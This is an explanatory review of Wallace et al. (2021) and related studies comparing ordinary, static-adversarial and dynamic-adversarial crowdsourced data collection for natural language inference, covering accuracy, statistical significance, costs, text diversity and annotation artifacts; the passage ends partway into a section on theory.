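# "Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit" (Wallace et al., 2021)

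## The question the study set out to answer

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace et al., 2021) compares three ways of having crowd workers write training examples for a language model. Workers in the ordinary group wrote examples without interacting with a model, those in the static group tried to fool a model that never changed, and those in the dynamic group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. After 20 rounds, models trained on the dynamic examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on the ordinary examples.

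Earlier experiments had stopped after a few rounds, and their results were mixed. The most careful of them found that examples written to fool a model were often worse training data than ordinary examples. The models involved all date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are useful here only for comparing ways of collecting data.

### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

The task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true given the premise. One of the study's ten premises is a paragraph about the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday, which mentions that his father was the third of ten children. A crowd worker wrote the hypothesis "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The paragraph entails this without mentioning uncles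 or aunts, and the model the worker was trying to fool got it wrong. The paragraph does not entail that Faraday's wife was called Margaret Hastwell, because that was his mother's name.

Most NLI datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. In an example from Meta AI (2020), the premise is that Socrates is a man and men are mortal. This entails that Socrates is mortal, contradicts the claim that he is immortal, and is neutral on whether he is a philosopher. Wallace and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, "not entailed", because people often disagree about which of the two applies.

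NLI was also a good task for studying data quality because its datasets have a bad reputation. For the two big ones, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) describes how workers save effort by using routines. For example, a worker who needs a false statement can add "not" to a true one. A model can then learn that "not" signals contradiction and predict the label without using the premise.

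Such an accidental pattern is called an annotation artifact. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for artifacts by removing the premises and training a simple classifier on the hypotheses, using only single words and word pairs. Nobody can do the task properly without the premise, yet the classifier did well. Poliak and colleagues ran a similar check on ten NLI datasets that year, and in six of them a model given only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label.

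Models pick up artifacts during fine-tuning. Systems such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA first train on a large body of general text and are then fine-tuned on a smaller set of labeled examples for one task. If a shortcut works on those examples, the model is likely to learn it. It will also score well on test examples from the same workers, who have the same habits, so the problem may only show up when the wording changes.

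### Writing against a model

In adversarial data collection, workers try to write examples that a model gets wrong. A worker reads a premise, writes a hypothesis and immediately sees the prediction of a live model, called the model in the loop. If the prediction is wrong, other people check the example without the model's help, and if they agree with the worker's label, the worker usually earns a bonus. In dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), the researchers then retrain the model on the data they have gathered and start another round with the new version.

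The hope is that this process removes artifacts by itself. Suppose a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. Writers will find that out and submit true statements with "not" in them. Once those are in the training data, such statements stop fooling the model, and the writers have to look for another weakness. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) made roughly this argument in *Adversarial NLI*: people can use a bias to fool the model, and so produce useful training examples, until the bias is gone.

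Facebook AI built Dynabench, a public web platform for running such loops, and Wallace and colleagues wrote their code on top of it. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described the platform and its first four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They thought a model in the loop was clearly useful for testing models, but were much less sure that the resulting examples were good for training them.

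That doubt is reasonable, because a collection of hard examples makes a demanding test but may be poor training data if it leaves out most ordinary examples.

### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment comparing adversarial with ordinary data collection, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with a BERT-based classifier for detecting offensive messages, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They collected 1,000 of these in each of three rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

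The classifier became harder to fool. Workers could earn up to five points per game, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Dinan and colleagues compared the two training methods using F1 on the offensive class, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of messages it flags that are actually offensive. On the adversarial test messages, the classifier with three rounds of adversarial training scored 67.6, against 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary messages. On the ordinary test messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored lower, 83.7 against 88.0.

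So each classifier, unsurprisingly, did better on the kind of messages it had trained on. On the ordinary test, the two arms were almost level after one round (83.0 adversarial, 83.3 ordinary) and after two (85.3 and 85.8), but in the third round the ordinary arm kept improving while the adversarial arm got worse. Dinan and colleagues suspected that the classifier had become too specialized in adversarial messages. Three rounds are too few to call this a pattern, but the decline gave some reason to doubt that more rounds would help.

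### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues applied the method to NLI on a much larger scale, collecting about 163,000 training examples, again over three rounds. The model in the loop was BERT in the first round and a group of stronger RoBERTa models in the second and third. In both later rounds, the training data also included the examples from earlier rounds. Writers got up to five attempts per premise in the first round and up to ten in the later rounds.

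The fooling rate, the share of written examples that the model got wrong and human checkers got right, was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The slight rise in the third round coincided with the addition of news, fiction and other genres, and on Wikipedia passages alone the rate fell again, to 6.9%. Some of the large drop after the first round probably came from the switch to RoBERTa, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

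Nie and colleagues took the combined SNLI and MultiNLI training data, about 943,000 examples, and replaced part of it with an equal number of their own adversarial examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on first-round adversarial examples and from 31.1% to 40.5% on third-round ones. It barely changed on SNLI (93.2% to 93.3%) and MultiNLI. The researchers concluded that adversarial data is more efficient per example than normally collected data.

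The gain was almost entirely on adversarial tests. Swapping in adversarial examples did no harm on ordinary tests, though ordinary examples still made up more than four fifths of the mixture. Part of the improvement may also have come from training on longer texts, since SNLI's premises are short image captions and the adversarial examples used passages of several sentences. Nobody had written ordinary hypotheses for the same passages, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the adversarial setup itself.

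Nie and colleagues also conceded that ordinary data collection is probably cheaper than adversarial collection, and suggested that future work compare the cost and time of each. Kiela and colleagues later estimated that one adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to create and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

### One round, with random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) added the missing control group in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The task was to answer a question by marking the right words in a passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA, and one wrote without a model. All three groups saw the same passages, wrote five questions for each and earned a base pay of $0.75 per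 passage. In the two adversarial groups, each question that fooled the model earned another $0.15, so fooling it with all five questions doubled the pay for that passage. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Each group produced around 50,000 questions, from which the researchers drew smaller training sets. For each passage, they put the questions that had fooled BERT in one set, the same number of random questions from the same adversarial group in a second, and the same number of random questions from the ordinary group in a third. The sets therefore matched in total size, about 11,300 questions, and in the number of questions per passage. The researchers repeated this for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set. Because writers had been assigned to groups at random, a difference between the resulting models could be attributed to how the questions were collected.

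They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets, ten times each, and tested them on older adversarial questions and on 12 outside datasets covering material such as news, trivia and biomedical text. The table gives some of RoBERTa's results as the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same group | Trained on questions written with no model |
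|---|---|---|---|
| Older adversarial questions, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Older adversarial questions, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on the adversarial sets gave clearly better results on the adversarial tests. On other tests, RoBERTa trained on the questions that had fooled BERT did worse than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially. Adversarial data hurt BERT's performance more. Ordinary data was significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. When the researchers added the new questions to the 23,100 examples that the models had originally trained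 on, the adversarial sets matched the ordinary ones on more of the tests, though not on all.

On all 12 outside datasets, RoBERTa did better when trained on random questions from the adversarial group than when trained on only the questions that had fooled the model. The attempts as a whole seem to have been more useful than the successes alone, so a researcher who discards the failed attempts may be losing some of the better training data.

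Kaushik and colleagues also offered an explanation for the losses. In their held-out samples of about 1,100 questions each, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, and writers who wanted the bonus learned not to ask about them. The adversarial training set therefore had too few questions of this ordinary kind.

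This account depends on there being only one round. BERT stayed the same throughout, so writers could keep returning to the same weak spots. If the researchers had retrained it, those weak spots should have shrunk, and the writers would have had to find others. Over enough rounds, the examples might cover most of the task. Kiela and colleagues had already predicted something similar, writing that annotators would fix any model bias "in the limit", but they had no long experiment to support it.

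Wallace and colleagues turned the prediction into a testable hypothesis that many rounds of DADC would improve accuracy on independent questions that nobody had written to fool a model, which one round had not done. Two of the four researchers, Kiela and Williams, had worked on Adversarial NLI, and Kiela had also worked on the randomized study with the discouraging result. The test required many more rounds than anyone had tried, an arm of ordinary data collection that ran just as long, and a test set that came from neither arm.

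## The 20-round experiment and its effect on model accuracy

Running three arms for 20 rounds is expensive, so Wallace and colleagues limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Every hypothesis in every arm was about one of these paragraphs. Kiela (2022), in *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, gave four reasons for this choice: the team could afford many rounds, it had some hope of reaching saturation, the paragraphs offered a broad range of phenomena, and the team could write a test set with wide coverage.

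Saturation here means the point where writers have tried most kinds of hypotheses about a paragraph and the model learns little from new ones. No project could pay for enough examples to reach that point with thousands of premise paragraphs. The study used only ten, so each arm could collect about 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph over the 20 rounds. This made it possible to study DADC "in the limit", though only for those ten paragraphs.

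### How a round worked

The starting model was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. It could therefore perform the task before the first worker wrote any examples.

Writers in each arm produced about 550 hypotheses per round. Those in the static and dynamic arms saw the model's predictions live and earned bonuses for fooling it. Three to five other workers then relabeled each example to check the writer's label.

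After every round, the researchers trained a separate RoBERTa-large model on all the data collected so far in each arm, which gave them an accuracy curve for each arm. Only the dynamic arm's writers then tried to fool the new model, while the static arm's writers worked against the starting model in every round.

The second round of labeling matters because many NLI examples are debatable. If a paragraph makes a hypothesis very likely but not certain, a writer who sees the model answer "entailed" has a reason to label it "not entailed", and vice versa. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, used this study's interface to illustrate how easily such designs can bias subjective labels against the model. He was criticizing adversarial test sets, and called adversarial collection promising for training data. In this study, any bias that survived the relabeling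 would have put doubtful labels into the adversarial training sets, which should have made those arms look worse.

### The expert test set

To compare the three arms fairly, the team needed test examples that came from none of them. Three of the study's authors wrote 680 hypotheses about the ten paragraphs, and five other researchers wrote another 320, all without a model in the loop. The team removed 21, leaving 979. People scored 93.2% on this set, disagreeing with the official label on about 67 examples, so a model couldn't be expected to score much higher.

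According to Kiela, the test was meant to cover a wide range of NLI phenomena. It therefore measures how many kinds of inference a model can handle, and it isn't designed to match the mix of hypotheses that ordinary crowd workers write. This probably helps the adversarial arms a little, because researchers trying to cover many phenomena will write a good number of subtle examples, as will workers trying to fool a strong model. The gap might have been smaller on a test written by new crowd workers with ordinary instructions.

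Wallace and colleagues released their data on GitHub, and *tasksource* (2023), which puts several hundred language datasets into a common format, includes it.

### Accuracy over 20 rounds

After four rounds, or about 2,200 examples per arm, the model trained on ordinary examples was the most accurate. Its accuracy then leveled off, while the static and dynamic adversarial arms kept improving. By the end of the experiment, the dynamic arm was first, the static arm second and the ordinary arm last. The best dynamic model reached 84.4% accuracy.

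The change in order helps explain the disappointing results of earlier experiments, none of which ran for more than three rounds. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped that early, they would probably have recommended ordinary data too.

Ordinary data probably leads early because the first few hundred hypotheses cover the common ways of writing about a paragraph, which the model most needs to learn. Adversarial writers skip some of these because the model already gets them right. Later, ordinary writers mostly repeat the same patterns, so another 550 examples add little.

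The headline figure of 26% fewer errors corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 5.5 percentage points. The best dynamic model got 15.6% of the test wrong. If that is 26% less than the ordinary arm's error rate, the ordinary arm got about 21.1% wrong, for an accuracy of about 78.9%. On 979 examples, this comes to roughly 153 mistakes against 206. These counts come from the published percentages and could be off by a few.

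The model trained on dynamic data made about 53 fewer mistakes than the one trained on ordinary data, a gain of 5.5 percentage points in accuracy. This closed nearly two fifths of the gap between the ordinary model and human accuracy, which was 93.2%. The gain is substantial for the same number of training examples, but the dynamic model still made more than twice as many mistakes as people did.

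### Could the gap be luck?

One model can make more mistakes than another just because of which examples happen to be in the test set. McNemar's test is the usual check for this when two classifiers are evaluated on the same test set. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that it uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Examples that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which model is better.

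Call the number of examples that only the dynamic model gets right *b*, and the number that only the ordinary model gets right *c*. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two models were equally good, *b* and *c* should be about the same and the statistic should be small. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and one above 6.63 is significant at the 1% level.

With the derived counts, *b* − *c* is 53 however the mistakes are distributed, because shared mistakes cancel out. The total *b* + *c* depends on how many mistakes the models have in common:

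| Mistakes in common | Only dynamic right (b) | Only ordinary right (c) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 153 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 106 | 53 | 17.7 |
| 153 | 53 | 0 | 53.0 |

The first row shows the least favorable case possible, which is unrealistic because some examples are hard for any model. Even in that case, the difference between the dynamic and ordinary models is significant at the 1% level (p ≈ 0.005), so it is very unlikely to be due to which test examples the researchers happened to write.

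This calculation treats the 979 test examples as independent, but they aren't quite. They come from only ten paragraphs, with around 98 examples each, and a model that misreads a paragraph may get several of its examples wrong. The uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than the p-value indicates, especially about results on other paragraphs.

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data also gives slightly different results depending on the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Wallace and colleagues therefore used five seeds. The seeds, the cost estimate and the tests on outside datasets discussed below appear in the September 2022 revision of the paper but not in the October 2021 version, which therefore lacks some of the most important caveats.

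### A model that was never in the loop

To test whether examples written to fool RoBERTa improve only RoBERTa, the researchers fine-tuned ALBERT, a pretrained model that no worker had tried to fool, on the data from each arm. ALBERT scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data.

The ranking is the same as before, which is good evidence that the dynamic examples are useful beyond the model used to collect them. However, the gap is smaller. ALBERT's error rate fell by 2.7 points, from 16.9% to 14.2%, compared with 5.5 points before, a relative reduction of 16% rather than 26%. Part of the advantage of dynamic data may therefore be specific to the model used in collection. ALBERT may also have had less to gain, since it did better than RoBERTa on the ordinary data.

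The ALBERT results also give a rough idea of how much the retraining contributed. Workers in the static and dynamic arms had the same kind of interface, feedback and incentive to fool a model, but only the dynamic arm's model changed, so comparing these two arms isolates the effect of retraining. Comparing the ordinary and static arms shows the combined effect of the live predictions, the bonuses and the attempt to fool a model.

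Switching from ordinary to static adversarial data raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and switching from static to dynamic data raised it by another 1.2. This suggests that retraining the model between rounds accounts for a little less than half of the total gain, and that collecting data against a fixed model accounts for the rest. The headline comparison shows a larger gain because it combines both effects.

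The 1.2-point difference is also less certain, since it amounts to about 12 examples out of 979. By McNemar's formula, a gap of 12 is significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagree on no more than 37 examples. To stay within that limit, they would need to share at least 127 of the roughly 139 mistakes the better model made. Two models trained on different examples would probably disagree more often than that. For the 26-example gap between the ordinary and dynamic data, the limit is 176 disagreements, which is much easier to meet.

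Retraining may still have made a difference, but a test of this size cannot reliably detect an effect this small. ALBERT's results alone are therefore inconclusive. With RoBERTa, the dynamic arm was also ahead of the static one.

The static arm's success is surprising, given the losses in accuracy that Kaushik and colleagues found with a fixed model. The two studies differ in task, length and test material. The last seems the most important, since Wallace and colleagues tested on the same paragraphs they had trained on.

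### What the extra accuracy costs

The accuracy curves compare the arms at equal numbers of examples, but dynamic examples cost roughly twice as much as ordinary ones, about the same ratio as in the earlier estimate for Adversarial NLI and SNLI.

A team that can afford only one or two thousand examples for a task like this should collect them the ordinary way. Four ordinary rounds cost about as much as two dynamic rounds, and ordinary collection produced the more accurate model even when both methods had four rounds.

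Dynamic collection looks better for a large budget, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. At double the price, 20 dynamic rounds cost as much as 40 ordinary rounds, which the experiment didn't include. The case for paying more relies on the plateau, because if ordinary data had stopped helping by round 20, another 20 rounds would probably not have closed the 5.5-point gap. That inference seems reasonable, but it would be weaker for a task with thousands of premises, where ordinary writers would have fresh material for much longer and accuracy might not plateau so soon.

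### No gain on outside datasets

The least encouraging result came from two existing test sets unrelated to the ten paragraphs. HANS contains pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will make mistakes. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't entail "the judge thanked the lawyer", though the words are identical. MNLI-mismatched is the part of MultiNLI's evaluation data that comes from genres missing from its training data.

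After twenty rounds, the models trained on dynamic, static and ordinary data all did about as well on both test sets as the starting model, with no measurable improvement.

The lack of improvement has plausible explanations. The starting model had already trained on MultiNLI, so it probably had little left to learn for MNLI-mismatched. Each arm also added only about 11,000 examples, little more than 1% of the size of SNLI and MultiNLI combined. It would be surprising if these examples, based on ten paragraphs from old books, changed a model's behavior on everything else. On the positive side, the adversarial data did no harm on these tests.

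The lack of improvement on HANS is harder to explain away. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, a well-known shortcut, and dynamic collection is supposed to remove shortcuts. If the writers had found this weakness and retraining had fixed it generally, accuracy on HANS should have gone up. Either the writers didn't use the weakness much, or the model learned to avoid the shortcut only on the paragraphs in the experiment.

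The second possibility also affects how to read the main result, because the training and test examples share their premises. A model trained on 1,100 hypotheses about one paragraph has seen many of the paragraph's facts restated and labeled. For example, training on the statement that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts makes it easier to label a test statement about the size of his father's family. The dynamic writers had to keep looking for new ways to fool the model, so they may have covered more of each paragraph's content than the ordinary writers did.

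On that reading, the 26% reduction partly reflects better knowledge of ten paragraphs, not only better inference. The expert test can't separate the two, and neither can HANS or MNLI-mismatched, which differ from the training data in too many ways. The natural test would have been new hypotheses about new Gutenberg paragraphs. If the model trained on dynamic data still did better on those, the case for a general improvement would be much stronger.

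### One collection per arm

Another weakness is that Wallace and colleagues collected each arm's data only once, which more test examples wouldn't fix. The five seeds show how much accuracy varies when a model is retrained on the same examples, but not how much it would vary if other workers wrote another 20 rounds.

Dietterich drew a similar distinction in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once. When they can run an algorithm ten times, he preferred a test that repeatedly splits the data in half and trains on each half, because it directly measures the variation that comes from the choice of training set. In a study of data collection, that test would only reshuffle examples that the workers had already written. A full check would require collecting the data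 again, which would double the cost of an already expensive project.

The problem is probably worst for the dynamic arm, because each round depends on the ones before it. If a few inventive workers discover a good trick in the second round, the next model will learn to resist it, and workers in later rounds will write against a different model than they otherwise would have. A second run could therefore produce somewhat better or worse results.

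The workers may also have differed between arms, since Wallace and colleagues, unlike Kaushik and colleagues, don't report assigning them at random. If more skilled or motivated people ended up in the adversarial arms, perhaps because of the bonuses, their examples might have been better even without a model in the loop. Even with identical workers, a bonus and instant feedback can make people try harder. An ordinary arm that paid a bonus for hypotheses that other people judged to be varied or difficult would have shown how much of the gain depends on having a model in the loop.

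These objections apply mainly to the comparison with the ordinary arm. The static and dynamic arms offered much the same job, so there is less reason to think they attracted different people or motivated them differently. Their incentives could still come to differ over time, since a bonus is worth less to a writer as the model becomes harder to fool. The static-dynamic comparison, which best isolates the effect of retraining, is therefore the least confounded in the study, but it also has the smallest difference to detect.

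## How the collected examples changed over the rounds

Adversarial writing could easily produce narrow data. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned that a dataset made only of examples a model gets wrong can leave out whole skills the task requires, because the model has already mastered them. They called this "mode-seeking", meaning that the examples concentrate on a few weaknesses instead of covering the task. They were writing about benchmark test sets, but Wallace and colleagues saw the same risk for training data, where workers might drift toward a small set of odd sentences.

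The training sets made this less likely because they included failed attempts to fool the model as well as successful ones, provided the checkers agreed on the label. Kaushik and colleagues had already found that training on all the attempts worked better than training on the successes alone.

### Changes from round to round

Across rounds, the fooling rate stayed roughly constant in the static arm, apart from differences between workers, but fell in the dynamic arm as the model learned from earlier rounds. Because both arms ran at the same time of day and only the dynamic rate fell, the cause was probably the model getting harder to fool, at least on these ten paragraphs, rather than workers losing interest.

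Workers in the static arm fooled the fixed model at a steady rate, so they never ran out of ways to fool it. They had little need for new ideas, because a trick that worked in the second round would still work in the twentieth.

Sentence structure also became steadily more complex in the dynamic arm and hardly changed in the other two, as one would expect if retraining pushes workers to write harder sentences.

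The study's other text statistics pool all 20 rounds, so they can show differences between the arms but not whether the dynamic examples became more varied or contained fewer artifacts as the rounds progressed.

### Hypotheses from the last round

Wallace and colleagues published nine hypotheses from round 20, one from each arm for each of three paragraphs. The ordinary ones stay close to the text. "Old telephones have sheepskin over a cup or cylinder" nearly repeats a phrase from the paragraph on sound, and "Ruiz's experiment was on three men" changes the number of men in a paragraph where Ruiz experimented on one.

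A worker in the static arm fooled the model with "It turned out that basset hounds were immune to yellow fever." The paragraph reports negative results from injecting dogs with infected blood, but says only that the animals might not be susceptible. The correct label is therefore "not entailed", and choosing it requires knowing that basset hounds are dogs and noticing the word "might".

The dynamic arm produced the hypothesis about Faraday's nine uncles and aunts, which requires some counting. It also produced "The transmission due to the vibration can be attenuated with distances". The model's answer was marked wrong because the official label was "entailed", but a careful reader could defend the model's answer, since the sentence is awkward and nothing in the accompanying paragraph is about sound fading with distance.

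### Variety and complexity

The checking stage removed 30% of the ordinary hypotheses, 35% of the static ones and 37% of the dynamic ones, leaving 7,684, 7,102 and 6,911 examples respectively. The final models therefore trained on roughly 700 of the 1,100 hypotheses that workers had written for each paragraph. The dynamic model was the most accurate, although it had the least training data.

For the text statistics, the researchers randomly cut the two larger sets down to 6,911 examples.

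| Measure | Ordinary | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to nearest example (BLEU) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Sentence structure (Yngve score) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The dynamic arm has the largest vocabulary, but its hypotheses are also about 20% longer than the ordinary ones, so the same number of examples contains about 84,000 words instead of 70,000. The number of different words in English text grows roughly with its length raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6. By that rule, the extra length alone would add between 7.5% and 11.5% to the vocabulary, and the actual increase was about 7.5%. The number of different word pairs rose by 10%, while the total number of pairs rose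 by 22%. Given the difference in length, neither count is good evidence that the dynamic writers used more varied language.

Length also explains most of the difference in reading level. The Flesch-Kincaid formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

If each hypothesis is one sentence, the dynamic workers wrote longer sentences with much the same kind of words. The two extra words account for 0.78 of the 1.0 difference in grade, and only about 0.02 more syllables per word would account for the remaining 0.22.

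The similarity score is better evidence of variety. For each hypothesis, the researchers found the most similar other hypothesis in the same set, then averaged these similarities. They measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that two texts share. Lower scores mean more variety.

Only the dynamic examples were less alike than the ordinary ones. The static examples were slightly more alike, which is roughly what Bowman and Dahl's argument would predict for a fixed model, and retraining seems to have prevented this in the dynamic arm. The static examples were also longer than the ordinary ones, so length doesn't automatically lower the similarity score. The difference between the static and dynamic arms was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare texts, showed similar trends.

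The effect is small, though, at 1.7 points below the ordinary arm. Text diversity also has no standard measure, according to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which recommends reporting several scores that correlate weakly with one another. One is Self-BLEU, which is closely related to the score used here. The others measure how well the text compresses and how often long phrases recur, and would be worth calculating on the released data.

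The Yngve score measures how many grammatical pieces a sentence still needs after each word. *Syntactic complexity measures for detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Roark, Mitchell and Hollingshead, 2007) works through the sentence "she was a cook in a school cafeteria". After "she", the sentence still needs a verb phrase, so the word scores 1. After the first "a", two pieces are missing, the noun "cook" and the phrase "in a school cafeteria", so it scores 2. The scores for all eight words are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0. They add up to 9 and average 1.125.

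The dynamic arm's average complexity score of 2.3 is significantly higher than the static arm's 2.1. But Roark and colleagues pointed out that long noun phrases can raise the score without making a sentence hard to understand. For example, one dynamic hypothesis from round 20 begins "The American Public Health Association meeting". If a parser treats this as a single flat phrase, its six words score at least 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 2.5, mostly because of the organization's name. Some of the dynamic arm's added complexity may come from phrases like this.

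### Artifacts

Wallace and colleagues checked for two known artifacts. They trained RoBERTa-large on the hypotheses without the premises and measured how often it predicted the label correctly on held-out examples from the same arm. They also took the hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the premise and measured what fraction were labeled "entailed". If that fraction were high, a model trained on the data would learn to treat overlapping words as a sign of entailment.

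Both figures depend on how common each label is. In the ordinary arm, 58.5% of examples were "not entailed", so a model could score 58.5% by always giving that answer. Wallace and colleagues didn't adjust for this, but readers can do so using the published label shares.

| Percentage | Ordinary | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the premise | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Accuracy of always guessing "not entailed" | 58.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
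| Difference | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| "Entailed" among high-overlap examples | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| "Entailed" among all examples | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| Difference | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Without the adjustment, the dynamic arm's accuracy is 5.7 points lower than the ordinary arm's, which suggests far fewer clues in the hypotheses. With the adjustment, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points, which could easily be chance because each arm has at most 1,000 held-out examples. The static arm does better than the dynamic arm on this measure, so retraining doesn't seem to have helped.

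The test is also harder to interpret with only ten paragraphs. Even without the premises, a model can learn facts from the training hypotheses, such as the name of Faraday's mother, and use them to label similar hypotheses correctly without relying on any writing habit.

The adjustment makes the dynamic arm look better on word overlap. In the ordinary arm, high-overlap hypotheses were 12.7 points more likely to be entailed than hypotheses in general. The difference was less than half as large in the static arm and only 1.9 points in the dynamic arm, where high overlap barely predicted entailment. Wallace and colleagues didn't publish the number of high-overlap examples, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge.

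Even so, the dynamic model did no better on HANS, perhaps because 7,000 examples were too few to undo a pattern it had learned from its original training data.

The study does not test whether variety, complexity or fewer artifacts caused the gain in accuracy. The dynamic examples differ from the ordinary ones in all these ways, and also in subject matter. One could investigate this by training on dynamic and ordinary examples of matching length, or by paying ordinary writers for variety. According to Bowman and Dahl, the creators of the Chinese NLI dataset OCNLI offered writers bonuses for examples that avoided overused words and constructions.

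### Debatable labels

Some of the apparent difficulty could also come from doubtful labels. The interface prompted annotators for statements that were either true or "not definitely true" given the passage, which leaves room for borderline cases. The hypothesis about sound fading with distance may be an example of the bias against the model that Bowman warned about in his 2022 talk.

Blind relabeling is a good defense against mislabeled examples. The checkers didn't see the writer's label, and nobody could both write and check examples. An example was kept if the first three checkers agreed. If they didn't, two more checked it, and it was kept if four of the five agreed.

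The defense isn't complete, however. If a statement is so debatable that each checker is equally likely to choose either label, all three of the first checkers will side with the writer 12.5% of the time. In another 9.4% of cases, two of the three will side with the writer, and so will both extra checkers. About 22% of such statements would therefore pass with the writer's label. If adversarial writers consistently label borderline statements against the model, some of that bias will get through. The higher removal rates in the adversarial arms suggest that these writers did produce more doubtful examples, though the checks caught many of them.

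Filtering can also go too far and remove nearly all the ambiguous examples. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, looked for signs of this in models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, on Adversarial NLI, or on all three. They tested the models on examples that 100 people had labeled. The models were similarly accurate, but the one trained only on adversarial data was much too confident, especially where people disagreed. Adding the ordinary data largely fixed the problem. Li and Michael noted that the adversarial data also differed from the test examples in other ways, which might explain the overconfidence. Wallace and colleagues had at least trained their models on a lot of ordinary data before introducing any adversarial examples.

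### Good for training, bad for testing

Bowman thought adversarial data was promising for training but called it "unfixably broken" as a source of benchmark test sets. A model will score zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes, and similar models will do badly too. One could build the same kind of test for a person, and it would be absurd to conclude from their score that they can't understand language.

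Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this concern with 18 models. They removed the easy examples from four existing datasets with an algorithm called AFLite, using each model in turn to identify those examples. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

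The tests became harder for every model, but the models' ranking changed depending on which model filtered the examples. All but the weakest models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. On the two NLI datasets, filtering with stronger models also left more examples whose labels people disagreed on.

There is less evidence about examples that people wrote to fool a model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, which workers had written against RoBERTa, while most other models scored around chance. Phang and colleagues took this as a sign that such examples are especially hard for the model they were written to fool. But only two of their 18 models had been targeted in the datasets they examined, so they didn't consider the result conclusive.

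## What theory and later data collection add

The 20-round study is a single experiment, so it doesn't show whether the dynamic arm would have kept improving for another 20 or 100 rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied that question mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* and proved that three rounds can reduce error a great deal, but that much further progress isn't guaranteed.

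### The loop as a mathematical model

Their model has a target distribution, which covers every example that matters, and a starting distribution, which stands for ordinary data. Each round has three steps:

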